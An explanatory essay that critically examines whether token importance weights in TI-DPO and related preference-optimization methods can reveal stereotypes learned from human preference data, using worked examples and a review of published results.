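# Can Token Importance Scores Reveal Bias Learned from Preference Data?

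## What is claimed for token importance scores?

Developers usually finish training large language models with human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred ones. The model can also learn the annotators' stereotypes from these judgements. A token importance score is a number assigned to a word, or piece of a word, in such an answer. Researchers mostly compute these scores to improve training or to explain what a model wrote. Some have also suggested using them to find out which stereotypes a model has learned from its preference data.

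Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) make a bold version of that suggestion in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*. Their training method, TI-DPO, gives each token in a training response its own weight. In an appendix on bias, they concede that TI-DPO, like the older method it builds on, may learn stereotypes from its data. But they argue that whenever it does, the "specific biased tokens", such as pronouns and adjectives, will get high weights. They write that this makes the source of the bias "explicit and detectable" and offers a direct way to mitigate it. In their view, methods that treat a response as one unit cannot do this.

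Token importance scores would be useful if they could reveal bias learned from preference data. TI-DPO has to compute them for training anyway, which roughly doubles the training time, so an auditor could inspect them with little extra work. The scores also belong to particular words in particular training examples, which seems to offer a way to trace a bias back to the data. ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, chose the TI-DPO paper, *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, for an oral presentation in 2026.

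### From a labelled pair to a training loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the response. The logarithm of that probability is therefore a sum with one term per token.

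A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, the chosen one and the rejected one. In the standard procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the model writes both responses and a person says which is better. Another language model, working from a written rubric, can also supply the label. Here is an invented pair, for a prompt that asks for a one-sentence introduction of a surgeon called Dr. Lee:

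- Chosen: "Dr. Lee is a brilliant surgeon, and he will see you on Monday."
- Rejected: "Dr. Lee is a gentle surgeon, and she will see you on Monday."

The two sentences differ in one adjective and one pronoun. The label records only that somebody preferred the first sentence.

To turn such choices into numbers, researchers commonly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for how preferable it is, and that the probability of choosing one response over another depends on the gap between their rewards:

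$$\Pr(\text{annotator picks }y_w)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the two rewards are equal, annotators pick each response half the time. When the rewards differ by 1, annotators pick the response with the higher reward about 73% of the time, and when they differ by 3, about 95%.

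Nobody observes these rewards directly. The older approach trains a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Training minimizes the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with a high reward, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps it close to the reference model, usually a copy of itself from before preference training.

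Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about the best possible model under that penalty. It takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The divisor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and in practice it is far too expensive to compute. But solving the equation for the reward gives

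$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

and the last term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the term cancels as soon as one reward is subtracted from the other. Now put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one, and write $d(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for how far it has moved from the reference model on a response $y$. The DPO loss for one pair is then

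$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,d(y_w)-\beta\,d(y_l)\big)$$

Training minimizes the average of this quantity over all pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement than the older pipeline and more stable in training.

The loss compares whole responses, but the log of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so each half of the comparison breaks up in the same way:

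$$\beta\,d(y)=\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model in training gives the token at position $t$, after the prompt and all earlier tokens, and $q_t$ is the probability that the reference model gives it there. Each term on the right is an implicit token reward: the log of how much likelier the trained model makes a token than the reference model does, times $\beta$.

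For the surgeon pair, we can calculate the loss with $\beta=0.1$, the value Yang and colleagues use. Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so every log ratio is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose training then makes "brilliant" twice as likely at its place in the sentence and "he" 25% more likely, makes "gentle" half as likely and "she" 20% less likely, and changes nothing else. The log ratios are now 0.69 and 0.22 in the chosen sentence and −0.69 and −0.22 in the rejected one. Their sums differ by 1.83, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.18. The model now implies a 55% chance that an annotator picks the sentence with "brilliant", and the loss has fallen to 0.61.

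### How a stereotype gets in

Rafailov and colleagues also show that a single training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger the more wrongly the model currently ranks the two, and the same multiplier applies to every token in the pair. The shared opening, "Dr. Lee is a", cancels because those words have the same context in both sentences. The step then pushes "brilliant" and "he" up and "gentle" and "she" down, regardless of the annotator's reason for the choice.

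One such pair will hardly affect the model, but a pattern over thousands of pairs will. Suppose annotators judge mostly on quality but feel slightly more at ease with a male surgeon, which adds 0.4 to the reward they assign. By the Bradley-Terry formula, when two introductions are otherwise equally good, they will choose the one with "he" about 60% of the time. No single label looks prejudiced, but DPO fits the reward that best explains the choices, and that reward includes a bonus for male surgeons. A labelling model with the same leaning would produce the same pattern, probably more consistently.

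Training can produce this bias even if the annotators have no such leaning. If the better-written introductions of surgeons in a dataset also happen to say "he" more often, training can reward the pronoun along with the quality. Yang and colleagues raise this kind of problem when they complain that DPO silently reinforces spurious correlations, such as the link between genders and professions. They are right, because a falling DPO loss looks the same whether the model is learning to write better introductions or to describe surgeons as men.

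### What the weights are supposed to add

TI-DPO multiplies each token's log ratio by a weight before summing, so some tokens count more in the loss than others. The weights come partly from an attribution score, a number meant to measure how much one input token contributed to a given output of the model. In *TIS-DPO*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) also criticize DPO for ignoring differences in importance between tokens, but they estimate the weights from differences in predicted probabilities, which Yang and colleagues consider a biased proxy.

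Token weights, implicit token rewards and attribution scores can all loosely be called token importance scores, but they measure different things and are easy to confuse. For example, a token can have a large weight in the loss even though training has barely changed its probability.

This distinction matters for the last part of the claim, that sequence-level methods cannot expose a bias in this way, because ordinary DPO is a sequence-level method and also yields a number for every token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) rederived the DPO loss with each token as a separate decision and arrived at the sum shown above. They concluded that DPO can perform "some type of credit assignment", meaning that it spreads the credit for a preferred response over its tokens. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says more cautiously that DPO leaves token-level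 credit implicit. Anyone who has a DPO-trained model and its reference model can compute the implicit token reward of "he" without changing the training. Whether that number helps find bias is an open question, as it is for TI-DPO's weights, but Yang and colleagues go too far in calling this "not feasible" with the older methods.

The rest of the claim, a few sentences in the appendix, consists of five statements, each of which could be true or false on its own.

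1. The score reflects the preference. "He" should get a high weight because it had something to do with the annotator's choice, and not because of its position in the sentence or some quirk in how the model predicts text. One could test this by reversing the labels, or replacing them with labels based on something else entirely, and seeing whether the weights follow.
2. Biased tokens score high. The direct test is to plant a stereotype in the preference data, train on it, and check whether the planted pronouns and adjectives come out near the top of the ranking.
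3. A reader can tell these tokens from legitimately important ones. "Brilliant" might score high because patients reasonably want a skilled surgeon, or because annotators associate brilliance with men. "He" might score high for the dull reason that the prompt had said Dr. Lee was a man. A fair test would show people the weights from biased and unbiased models without saying which is which, and count the false alarms as well as the hits.
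4. Bias that is present does not escape the scores. Yang and colleagues make no exceptions here: if the model reinforces a stereotype, the weights will show it. Taken literally, a set of weights with no suspicious tokens near the top would then be a clean bill of health. But suppose annotators prefer introductions that list a male surgeon's qualifications and leave out a female surgeon's. The words that matter are then missing from her introduction, and a missing word has no weight.
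5. The score leads to the source and to a remedy. A heavy pronoun is at most the place where the stereotype shows. Its source is whatever produced the label: an annotator, a set of guidelines, a labelling model, or an accident of which responses ended up in a pair together. As for the remedy, somebody still has to decide whether to delete the pair, relabel it or lower the weight, and then retrain and measure whether the model treats men and women more alike.

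How much of this has to hold depends on how the scores are used. A researcher who wants a list of suspicious pairs to read through can tolerate false alarms and many misses. Someone who wants to certify that a model is free of learned stereotypes most needs the fourth statement to be true, and it is the hardest to establish because it concerns every form a bias might take. The claim, as Yang and colleagues word it, covers both uses.

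### The evidence in the paper

Yang and colleagues present the claim as an argument ("we argue") and report no experiment on bias. Their results relate to the claim only indirectly, if at all.

Yang and colleagues' most relevant evidence is three case studies in which they shade the tokens of sample responses by weight. In the first, a user has a headache, and the dark shading falls on the advice to seek medical attention promptly and, in the bad response, on the suggestion to take painkillers casually. In the second, a user is overwhelmed by debt, and "certified advisor" stands out. The third concerns a programming error, and the heavily weighted words are about validating input and staying within bounds. The shading looks sensible in all three, but the researchers picked the prompts themselves, gave no count of how often the weights look sensible elsewhere, and had no independent readers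 judge them. None of the responses mentions a social group. The important words are also ones any reader would have underlined beforehand, which is an easier case than a pronoun in an otherwise ordinary sentence. Yang and colleagues conclude from the debt example that their weighting acts as a "semantic filter", but one example can illustrate that claim and hardly confirm it.

In the main experiments, which tested general ability, the researchers trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and scored them on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, truthfulness and instruction-following. TI-DPO averaged 62.3, against 57.7 for DPO and 62.1 for GRPO, the strongest rival method. In a further comparison that varied the token weights, the smallest model scored 0.868 on the paper's reliability measure with the full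 method, 0.800 with equal weights and 0.780 with random weights. So the weights contain something that helps training, but this is only weak evidence for the first statement, that they reflect the preference. Uneven weights could also help by steadying the training or by playing down filler words, and they could do either without picking out the reason for an annotator's choice.

Yang and colleagues prove that TI-DPO reaches a lower loss than DPO, but the proof assumes that a token's weight rises with its reward in chosen responses and falls with it in rejected ones. This assumption is nearly the same as the first statement, so the proof doesn't close the gap.

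They also tested training with wrong labels. With 40% label noise, DPO's accuracy fell from 69.3 to 60.1 and TI-DPO's only from 73.0 to 68.3. (The noise-free figures match the paper's averages for school mathematics, so that is probably the task.) This result does not show that TI-DPO protects against biased annotators, because the noise presumably comes from flipping labels at random, and random errors partly cancel. A stereotype shifts labels in the same direction every time, so training treats it like any other consistent preference. A method that is good at finding consistent preferences under noise may well learn it faster.

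The paper also does not name the preference data behind its results. The public code, *Token-importance Direct Preference Optimization (TIDPO)*, includes three preference datasets, from Anthropic, Stanford and StackExchange, but they are presented as a quick way to get started, not as the data behind the published figures. Its test scripts cover the gradient calculation, the loss and batch handling, but not bias. To check the weights against stereotypes in the original training data, an outsider would first have to ask Yang and colleagues what that data was.

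## How are the scores calculated, and do they reflect the preference?

TI-DPO's weights can expose a biased preference only if they depend on the preference, but the formula for the weights does not include the preference label. Labels affect the weights only through the model's training so far, and there is little reason to expect this indirect influence to make the weights highlight a stereotype.

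### The TI-DPO formula

A language model represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called its embedding. Its probabilities for the next token come from raw scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. To weight the tokens of a response, Yang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the response and take the largest logit at the final position, $\max_v L_v$. It belongs to the model's most confident guess at the next token.
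2. Calculate the gradient of this logit with respect to the embedding $e_i$ of each token in the response. The gradient gives the rate at which the logit would change if each number in the embedding changed slightly.
3. Add up the absolute values of the numbers in the gradient. This sum, the L1 norm, is the token's raw score: $I_i=\lVert\nabla_{e_i}\max_v L_v\rVert_1$.
4. Divide each raw score by the total for the response, so that the scores add up to one.
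5. Calculate a bell curve over the positions $t=0,\dots,T-1$ of a response with $T$ tokens: $P(t)=\exp\left(-\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2\right)$, with its peak in the middle, at $\mu=(T-1)/2$, and a standard deviation of $\sigma=T/4$.
6. Mix the two: $w_t=\lambda\,I_t/\sum_i I_i+(1-\lambda)\,P(t)$, with $\lambda=0.7$.

They repeat this for every batch during training, separately for the chosen and the rejected response.

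The bell curve steadies the weights when the gradients are noisy, and it is meant to offset language models' known tendency to neglect material in the middle of a long input. But how models use long documents is not evidence of where in a short answer an annotator will find the words that matter.

### What the formula measures

Step 2 computes the gradient of a next-token prediction. The chosen sentence in the surgeon pair was "Dr. Lee is a brilliant surgeon, and he will see you on Monday." After its full stop, the most likely next token is probably the marker that ends a response. (If the calculation stops one token earlier, it is the full stop itself.) So the raw score of "he" is roughly the pronoun's effect on the model's confidence that the response is over, which has very little to do with why somebody preferred the sentence. When Yang and colleagues introduce the formula, they call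 a token critical if it strongly affects the reward, but the calculation doesn't use a reward.

Using a raw logit also has a smaller technical problem. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token that raised every logit by the same amount would get a high score without changing any prediction.

The absolute values in step 3 remove the sign, so a token that makes the final prediction more confident gets the same score as one that makes it less confident by the same amount. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing method, makes the related criticism that the norm measures how strongly the output depends on a token, but not whether penalizing that token would work against the chosen response.

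The calculation does not use the preference label. Given the same model, a response gets the same weights whether an annotator chose it or rejected it. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, which has not been trained on any of these preferences, so reversing every label in the dataset would not change the weights in the first batch. The weights would begin to differ only after the first training step, when the different labels had produced slightly different models.

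The trained model could in principle carry a stereotype into TI-DPO's weights, but the formula doesn't measure the prediction where the stereotype would appear. A model with a stereotype about surgeons gives "he" a high probability after writing "Dr. Lee is a brilliant surgeon, and". TI-DPO's weight for "he" instead measures how the pronoun, as an input, affects a prediction six words later. Training could double the probability of "he" without changing that effect.

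The one definite meaning of a high weight is that the next training step will push the token's probability harder, in proportion to the weight. If TI-DPO gives biased pronouns high weights, as Yang and colleagues claim, then it also trains harder on those pronouns than on the rest of the sentence. Unless someone reads the weights and intervenes, the model may well learn the stereotype faster.

### The surgeon pair in numbers

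Here is the calculation for the chosen sentence, with invented gradients. The sentence has 15 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. The bell curve peaks at the middle token, "and", which comes right before "he".

If embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient for "he" were (0.2, −0.3), its raw score would be 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. In this example, the full stop scores 3.0 and "Monday" scores 2.0, since the last few tokens plausibly matter most for whether the sentence ends. All 15 scores add up to 10. Yang and colleagues call the values in step 5 "unnormalized", which suggests that they later divide each score by the total, but they do not write this step down. The table therefore shows the weight with and without this division.

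| Token | Raw score | Share of total | Weight, curve normalized | Weight, curve as written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.052 | 0.246 |
| and | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.047 | 0.314 |
| he | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.325 |
| Monday | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| full stop | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.263 |

With the normalized curve, the full stop has the highest weight, and nearly half of the weight of "he" comes from its position. If "he" opened a sentence with the same length and gradients, its weight would drop from 0.067 to 0.041. With the curve as written, position accounts for 89% of the weight of "he", and the word "and" ranks second only because it is in the middle of the sentence. An auditor who saw the last column might well report that the model had learned something about male surgeons.

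The rejected sentence contains "gentle" and "she". Suppose the gradient for "she" is (−0.2, 0.3), the opposite of the one for "he", and the other scores stay the same. Then "she" also has a raw score of 0.5 and a weight of 0.067. These numbers would be the same if the annotator had picked this sentence instead, because the label determines only which sentence's weighted sum the loss subtracts from the other's.

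The scale of the weights also matters, because weights that add up to one in each response shrink the difference between the two responses. With the log ratios used earlier, the two sentences differ by 1.83 under ordinary DPO, which implies a 55% chance that an annotator would pick "he". When the weights add up to one, the difference is 0.10 and the chance is 50.3%. Dutulescu and colleagues rescaled the weights to average one within each response when they reimplemented TI-DPO. On that scale, "he" gets a weight of 1.01, almost exactly the weight of 1 that ordinary DPO gives every token.

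### The published weights do not fit the formula

Yang and colleagues print the weights for their medical example, in which a user has a headache. The preferred answer, a single 16-word sentence, recommends "that you seek medical attention promptly and avoid self-medicating." "Promptly" has a weight of 1.00, "seek" 0.93, "avoid" 0.92, "self-medicating" 0.89, "medical" 0.87 and "attention" 0.85. Filler words have weights close to zero, such as 0.03 for "and" and 0.02 for "that".

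The formula cannot have produced these numbers without some further step. The check below is not in the paper, but it uses only the published formula and the published sentence.

"That" is the eighth word, almost exactly in the middle of the answer, where the bell curve is highest. Gradient scores are never negative, so the word's weight can't be lower than the curve's contribution. With the curve as written, this minimum is 0.3 × 0.99, or about 0.30, which is 15 times the published weight of 0.02. With the curve normalized, the minimum is 0.031 if each of the 16 words is one token, and 0.028 if the comma and the full stop are tokens too. Both are still above 0.02. If a model split "self-medicating" into four tokens, the minimum would fall to 0.022, which rounds to the published weight, but only if the gradient contributed almost nothing.

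The high weights are harder to explain. With a normalized curve, all the weights in a response add up to one, but those of the six heaviest words here add up to 5.46. Even with the curve as written, the weights for the entire answer could total no more than about 4 if it has 16 or 18 tokens.

Dividing every weight by the largest would put "promptly" at 1.00, but it would preserve the ratios, so "that" would still be far too heavy relative to "promptly". Yang and colleagues must either have subtracted the same amount from every weight before rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, or have printed the gradient scores without the bell curve, but the paper describes neither.

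Subtracting and stretching the weights makes them harder to use as evidence, because some word always ends up at or near 1.00, even when the original weights were nearly equal. In the medical example, original weights between 0.03 and 0.115 would be enough to produce roughly the published pattern, and a fourfold difference would then look fiftyfold. An auditor who applied the same scaling to a harmless sentence about a surgeon would also find a token at or near 1.00.

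The weights that Yang and colleagues report for whole benchmarks have the same problem. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the median weight is 0.75 and the lower quartile is 0.70. The formula implies an average weight of one divided by the number of tokens, or around 0.2 with the curve as written. If the reported figures cover all tokens, three quarters of the tokens weigh at least 0.70, which also fits badly with the idea that a few important words stand out. The proof that TI-DPO finds a better model than DPO assumes instead that weights are close to zero for all but a few critical tokens.

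### Better training does not validate the explanation

The best evidence for the weights is the ablation, in which Yang and colleagues replaced them with equal or random ones. The full method's advantage on reliability, mentioned earlier, also appears in the other categories. In mathematics, the smallest model scored 80.7 with the full method, 78.2 with equal weights and 77.8 with random weights, against 77.7 before training. With the full, equal-weight and random-weight methods respectively, it scored 34.6, 30.5 and 28.0 in reasoning, and 63.5, 58.0 and 55.0 in instruction-following.

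Part of this benefit seems to come from the bell curve. Removing it lowered the mathematics score from 80.7 to 79.7 and the reliability score from 86.8 to 82.5. Yang and colleagues also varied λ. At λ = 0, a token's weight depends only on its position, not on the gradient. The model still scored 79.8 on school mathematics and 80.8 on instruction-following, each 1.2 points below the best result. This is probably the smallest model again, since the figures match its main results, and ordinary DPO brought it to 79.0 and 78.0. On instruction-following, then, weights that ignore what the words are still gave 2.8 points of the best setting's 4-point gain over DPO. Some of the gain comes from TI-DPO's other new component, a triplet loss, which pulls the model's own output towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one.

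Yang and colleagues also tested whether the average of the five highest token weights correlated with whether the model answered correctly, using 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. The correlations ranged from 0.18 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to 0.35 on HumanEval, a programming test. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation, and a correlation of 0.18 on 100 questions could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues call the correlations weak and attribute this to noise and the many other things that affect whether an answer is correct.

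Even a strong correlation would not have shown that the scores are useful for an audit. It would show that answers with a high top score are more often correct, but not that the high scores fall on the right words or reflect what an annotator prefers. Response length may also explain some of the correlation. If the scores in a response add up to one, short responses tend to have higher top scores, and easy questions tend to get short answers.

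Yang and colleagues report a higher correlation, 0.65, between the typical weight and the improvement over DPO, calculated from six points, one for each benchmark. For two of the six, the improvement differs from the one in the paper's main results, and using the main results would raise the correlation to 0.87. Neither correlation gives information about individual words, because both compare whole benchmarks.

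A weight can lead to better training updates without correctly identifying what the model or the annotator relied on. Dutulescu and colleagues trained with a very low β, the setting that normally keeps a model close to its reference model, and ordinary DPO lost almost all its performance. They then kept β low but gave each token in the rejected responses a random weight between 0 and 1, which carries no information about the token. The model averaged 44.5 across 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.0 for ordinary DPO at its usual setting. The lower β and a higher learning rate probably account for part of that difference, but the random weights clearly helped to prevent the collapse by halving the average penalty on rejected responses.

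Their own weights averaged 47.8, compared with 45.7 for a constant weight with the same mean. Controls like this one and those in Yang and colleagues' ablation can establish that it matters which tokens get the weight, but not why, which an auditor needs to know.

It is also unclear how robust TI-DPO's training advantage is. Dutulescu and colleagues ran TI-DPO without the triplet loss on a 7-billion-parameter model and got an average score of 40.9, slightly below DPO's 41.0. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, got much worse results. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4, their TI-DPO model won 35% of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 49% for the DPO model and 34% for the model before preference training. They had tried several numerical precisions, learning rates and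 values of β, and say the cause needs further investigation. These results weaken the argument that the weights must be meaningful because they work so well. Like Yang and colleagues' successes, though, they do not show whether the weights are good explanations.

### What other token weights measure

Other researchers have proposed quite different weights for the same loss. We can test whether these weights reflect the preference by swapping the labels in the surgeon pair, so that the sentence with "she" becomes the chosen one, and checking whether the weights change.

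In OTPO, the method introduced in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025), the scores do not depend directly on which response was preferred. OTPO uses the model's internal representations to compare each token in one response with each token in the other. It then looks for the way to turn one response into the other with the least total change, where matching similar tokens counts as a small change. Tokens with a close counterpart in the other response get more weight, and tokens without one get less. Li and colleagues reason that if two answers to a question agree on something, it is probably relevant, such as the part that names Paris when the question is about the capital of France.

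The comparison is symmetrical, so swapping the labels doesn't change either response's weights. The surgeon sentences differ in "brilliant" and "gentle" and in "he" and "she", but OTPO would tend to play down these words, which is the opposite of what finding bias requires. The heaviest tokens would be "Dr. Lee is a", which cannot have influenced the choice because both sentences contain them.

Huang and colleagues come closer to the annotator's task with their method, AttentionPO. Before training, they show the model both responses, without the label, and ask which is better. They then measure the attention from the model's one-token verdict back to each token in the responses, which is how strongly the model draws on that token to produce the verdict. They do this twice, swapping the order of the responses, and average the results to cancel out any effect of order. This attention is used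 as the token's weight. If the model associates good surgeons with men, its attention might conceivably fall on "he", but this would be a bias the model had before preference training. The weights don't depend on the annotators' labels, so swapping the labels wouldn't change them.

The tokens with the highest average weights were not very revealing either. For one model they included "True", "Neutral", "False", "No" and "Yes", and for the other also fragments of negations such as "doesn". These words may well matter to a verdict on many responses. But Huang and colleagues had to correct for models' tendency to put a lot of attention on the first token regardless of its content (12.6% of the total in one model), and they explicitly do not assume that attention can be interpreted. In one experiment they trained a model with attention weights from a different, stronger model. Its win rate on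 ArenaHard, a test with difficult user requests, rose from 50% to 58%, so the better weights for training this model did not describe its own workings.

The labels can directly affect the weights in TIS-DPO, the 2024 method by Liu and colleagues that Yang and colleagues criticize. TIS-DPO contrasts two models, one that leans towards good answers and one that leans towards bad ones, and weights a token by how much likelier the first model makes it than the second. In the version that Dutulescu and colleagues tested, both models are trained with DPO, one with the labels as given and one with the labels reversed. Suppose the first model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.4. The log of the ratio is 0.41, and swapping the labels changes it to −0.41. Unlike TI-DPO's weight, this number depends on the preference and can be positive or negative. It is closely related to the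 implicit token reward, and it has the same limitation that a word training made likelier may not be one the annotator cared about. Another version creates the two models with prompts instead of training. The contrast then reflects what the model already associates with good and bad answers, and the labels don't affect it.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, want to limit the damage from wrong labels. Their theory says that a token should count less when its label is likely to be wrong and its gradient is large. (This gradient is taken with respect to the model's parameters, not the embeddings, but it is still striking that a large gradient lowers the weight here and raises it in TI-DPO.) Since nobody can observe how likely a label is to be wrong, they use a substitute. They rank all the tokens in a batch by the probability the model gives them, and at each position compare the rejected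 token's percentile with the chosen token's:

$$w_t=\gamma\,\exp\big(-\rho\,(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})\big)$$

$F_{l,t}$ is the percentile of the rejected token, $F_{w,t}$ is the percentile of the chosen token, $\gamma=1.5$, and $\rho=0.3$. If "he" is at the 80th percentile and "she" is at the 60th, the position gets a weight of 1.59. If the chosen and rejected labels are swapped, it gets 1.41.

So PORT's weights do respond to the label, but they measure whether it agrees with the probabilities the model already assigns. Zhu and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign of error, which could do harm where stereotypes are involved. If the model already gives "he" a higher probability for a surgeon, a pair that favours "she" is treated as a likely error and given less weight, although it could correct the model. Their experiments do not address this risk, because they flip labels either at a constant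 rate or more often when two responses are similar in quality, and never more often for one social group. The substitute is also rough, as its correlation with the quantity it stands in for was 0.45 over 8,752 tokens. It compares tokens at the same position, which works for the surgeon pair, but in two answers with different wording it may compare "brilliant" with a comma.

GAW-PO, the method by Dutulescu and colleagues, uses the label most directly. For each token in the rejected response, they calculate how the model's parameters would have to change to make that token more likely, then check whether the same change would also make the chosen response more likely. If it would, penalizing the token would also lower the chosen response's probability, so the token gets a low weight. If the change would make the chosen response less likely, the token gets a high weight. Tokens in the chosen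 response always keep a weight of one.

In the surgeon pair, making "she" more likely at this point in the sentence makes "he" less likely, so "she" should conflict with the chosen sentence and get a high weight, while "Monday" should get a low one. Swapping the labels puts "he" in the rejected sentence and makes it the conflicting word. In the three examples that Dutulescu and colleagues print, the weights identify errors rather well. The token "acid" got a low weight when "acidic" was the correct classification of a compound, and a high weight when that classification was wrong.

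This still doesn't detect bias, because "she" would conflict with the chosen sentence in any pair where the chosen answer says "he", whether the annotator cared about the pronoun or only liked "brilliant" better. GAW-PO might even protect a stereotype, because it also compares each rejected token with the average of all chosen responses in the dataset, and lowers the token's weight if it matches either the chosen response in its pair or that average. If chosen answers usually describe surgeons as men, a "he" in a rejected answer could match the average and receive little penalty.

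When a rejected answer repeats something from the chosen one, OTPO gives the repeated content more weight, while GAW-PO generally gives it less. At most one of these weightings can correctly reflect which words made the difference to the annotator. Yet the papers on both methods report improvements over DPO, with up to 10.9% more wins on AlpacaEval 2 for OTPO (Li and colleagues) and an average gain of about one point across 11 benchmarks for GAW-PO (Dutulescu and colleagues).

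| Method | A token gets a high weight if | Do swapped labels change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| TI-DPO (Yang and colleagues) | it strongly affects the last next-token prediction, or is near the middle | Not directly, only through later training |
| OTPO (Li and colleagues) | the other response contains something similar | Not directly |
| AttentionPO (Huang and colleagues) | the model attends to it when judging the pair | No |
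| TIS-DPO (Liu and colleagues) | the "good" model makes it likelier than the "bad" one (in chosen responses) | Yes, if the labels were used to train the two models |
| PORT (Zhu and colleagues) | the model finds the chosen token likelier than the rejected one at that position | Yes |
| GAW-PO (Dutulescu and colleagues) | it is in the rejected response and conflicts with chosen ones | Yes |

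## Does a preference label show which token was responsible?

A preference label compares two whole responses. It constrains what the token rewards in each response add up to, but not how that sum is divided among the tokens. A better formula than TI-DPO's would therefore not be enough for an auditor, even though some of the weights in the last section do respond to the label.

### One label, many divisions

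Suppose a model gives the chosen surgeon sentence a total reward of 1.2 and the rejected one a total of 0.2. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap of 1.0, which implies a 73.1% chance that an annotator picks the first sentence. Here are two ways to divide the 1.2:

| | Division A | Division B |
|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| "he" | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| All other tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Total, chosen sentence | 1.2 | 1.2 |
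| Total, rejected sentence | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of this choice | 0.731 | 0.731 |

Division A looks like a preference for skilled surgeons, and division B looks like a preference for male surgeons. Both fit the label equally well, as does a division that assigns all 1.2 to the full stop, and all three give the same DPO loss.

Reinforcement learning from a single score per response has the same problem. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes how the score arrives after the last token and then influences the update of every token, which "provides little discrimination among individual decisions". Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, make a similar complaint about GRPO and propose dividing the credit using a reward model's gradients. Their rule may well improve training, but it doesn't come from the annotators.

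### Moving credit without changing the preferences

More labels of the same kind would not remove this freedom entirely. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if different values of it predict exactly the same data, and token rewards are non-identifiable because of an operation called potential-based shaping:

$$r'(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text written so far, $a_t$ is the next token, and the potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to a text. When we add up the new rewards over a response, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. Only the potential of the finished response, which we can set to zero, and that of the prompt remain. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the gap between their totals stays the same. (*Towards Improving Reward Design in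 RL* (2025) gives a more general version in which a discount factor multiplies $\Phi(s_{t+1})$. Training on text usually sets this factor to 1.)

Division A becomes division B if the potential is −0.8 for every text that includes "brilliant" but has not yet reached the pronoun, and zero for all others. This subtracts 0.8 from "brilliant" and adds 0.8 to "he".

But any other word in place of "he" also gains 0.8. If "she" scored 0.2 there before, it now scores 1.0, the same as "he". So "he" can score 1.0 even if the annotators don't care whether the surgeon is a man, and an auditor who sees only the chosen sentence can't tell whether they do.

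Shaping also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is the model that best trades off reward against staying close to the reference model. From any unfinished text, shaping changes the total remaining reward by the same amount for every possible continuation, so the continuations compare with one another as before. Rafailov and colleagues extend this 1999 result in *From r to Q* by showing that the predicted preferences also stay the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that even a complete and error-free ranking of all possible responses could not distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

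One method uses this freedom deliberately. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, take an ordinary reward model and let it score the response after each token, although developers train such models to score finished responses. A token's reward is the change in the score:

$$\tilde r_t=R(x,y^{\le t})-R(x,y^{\le t-1})$$

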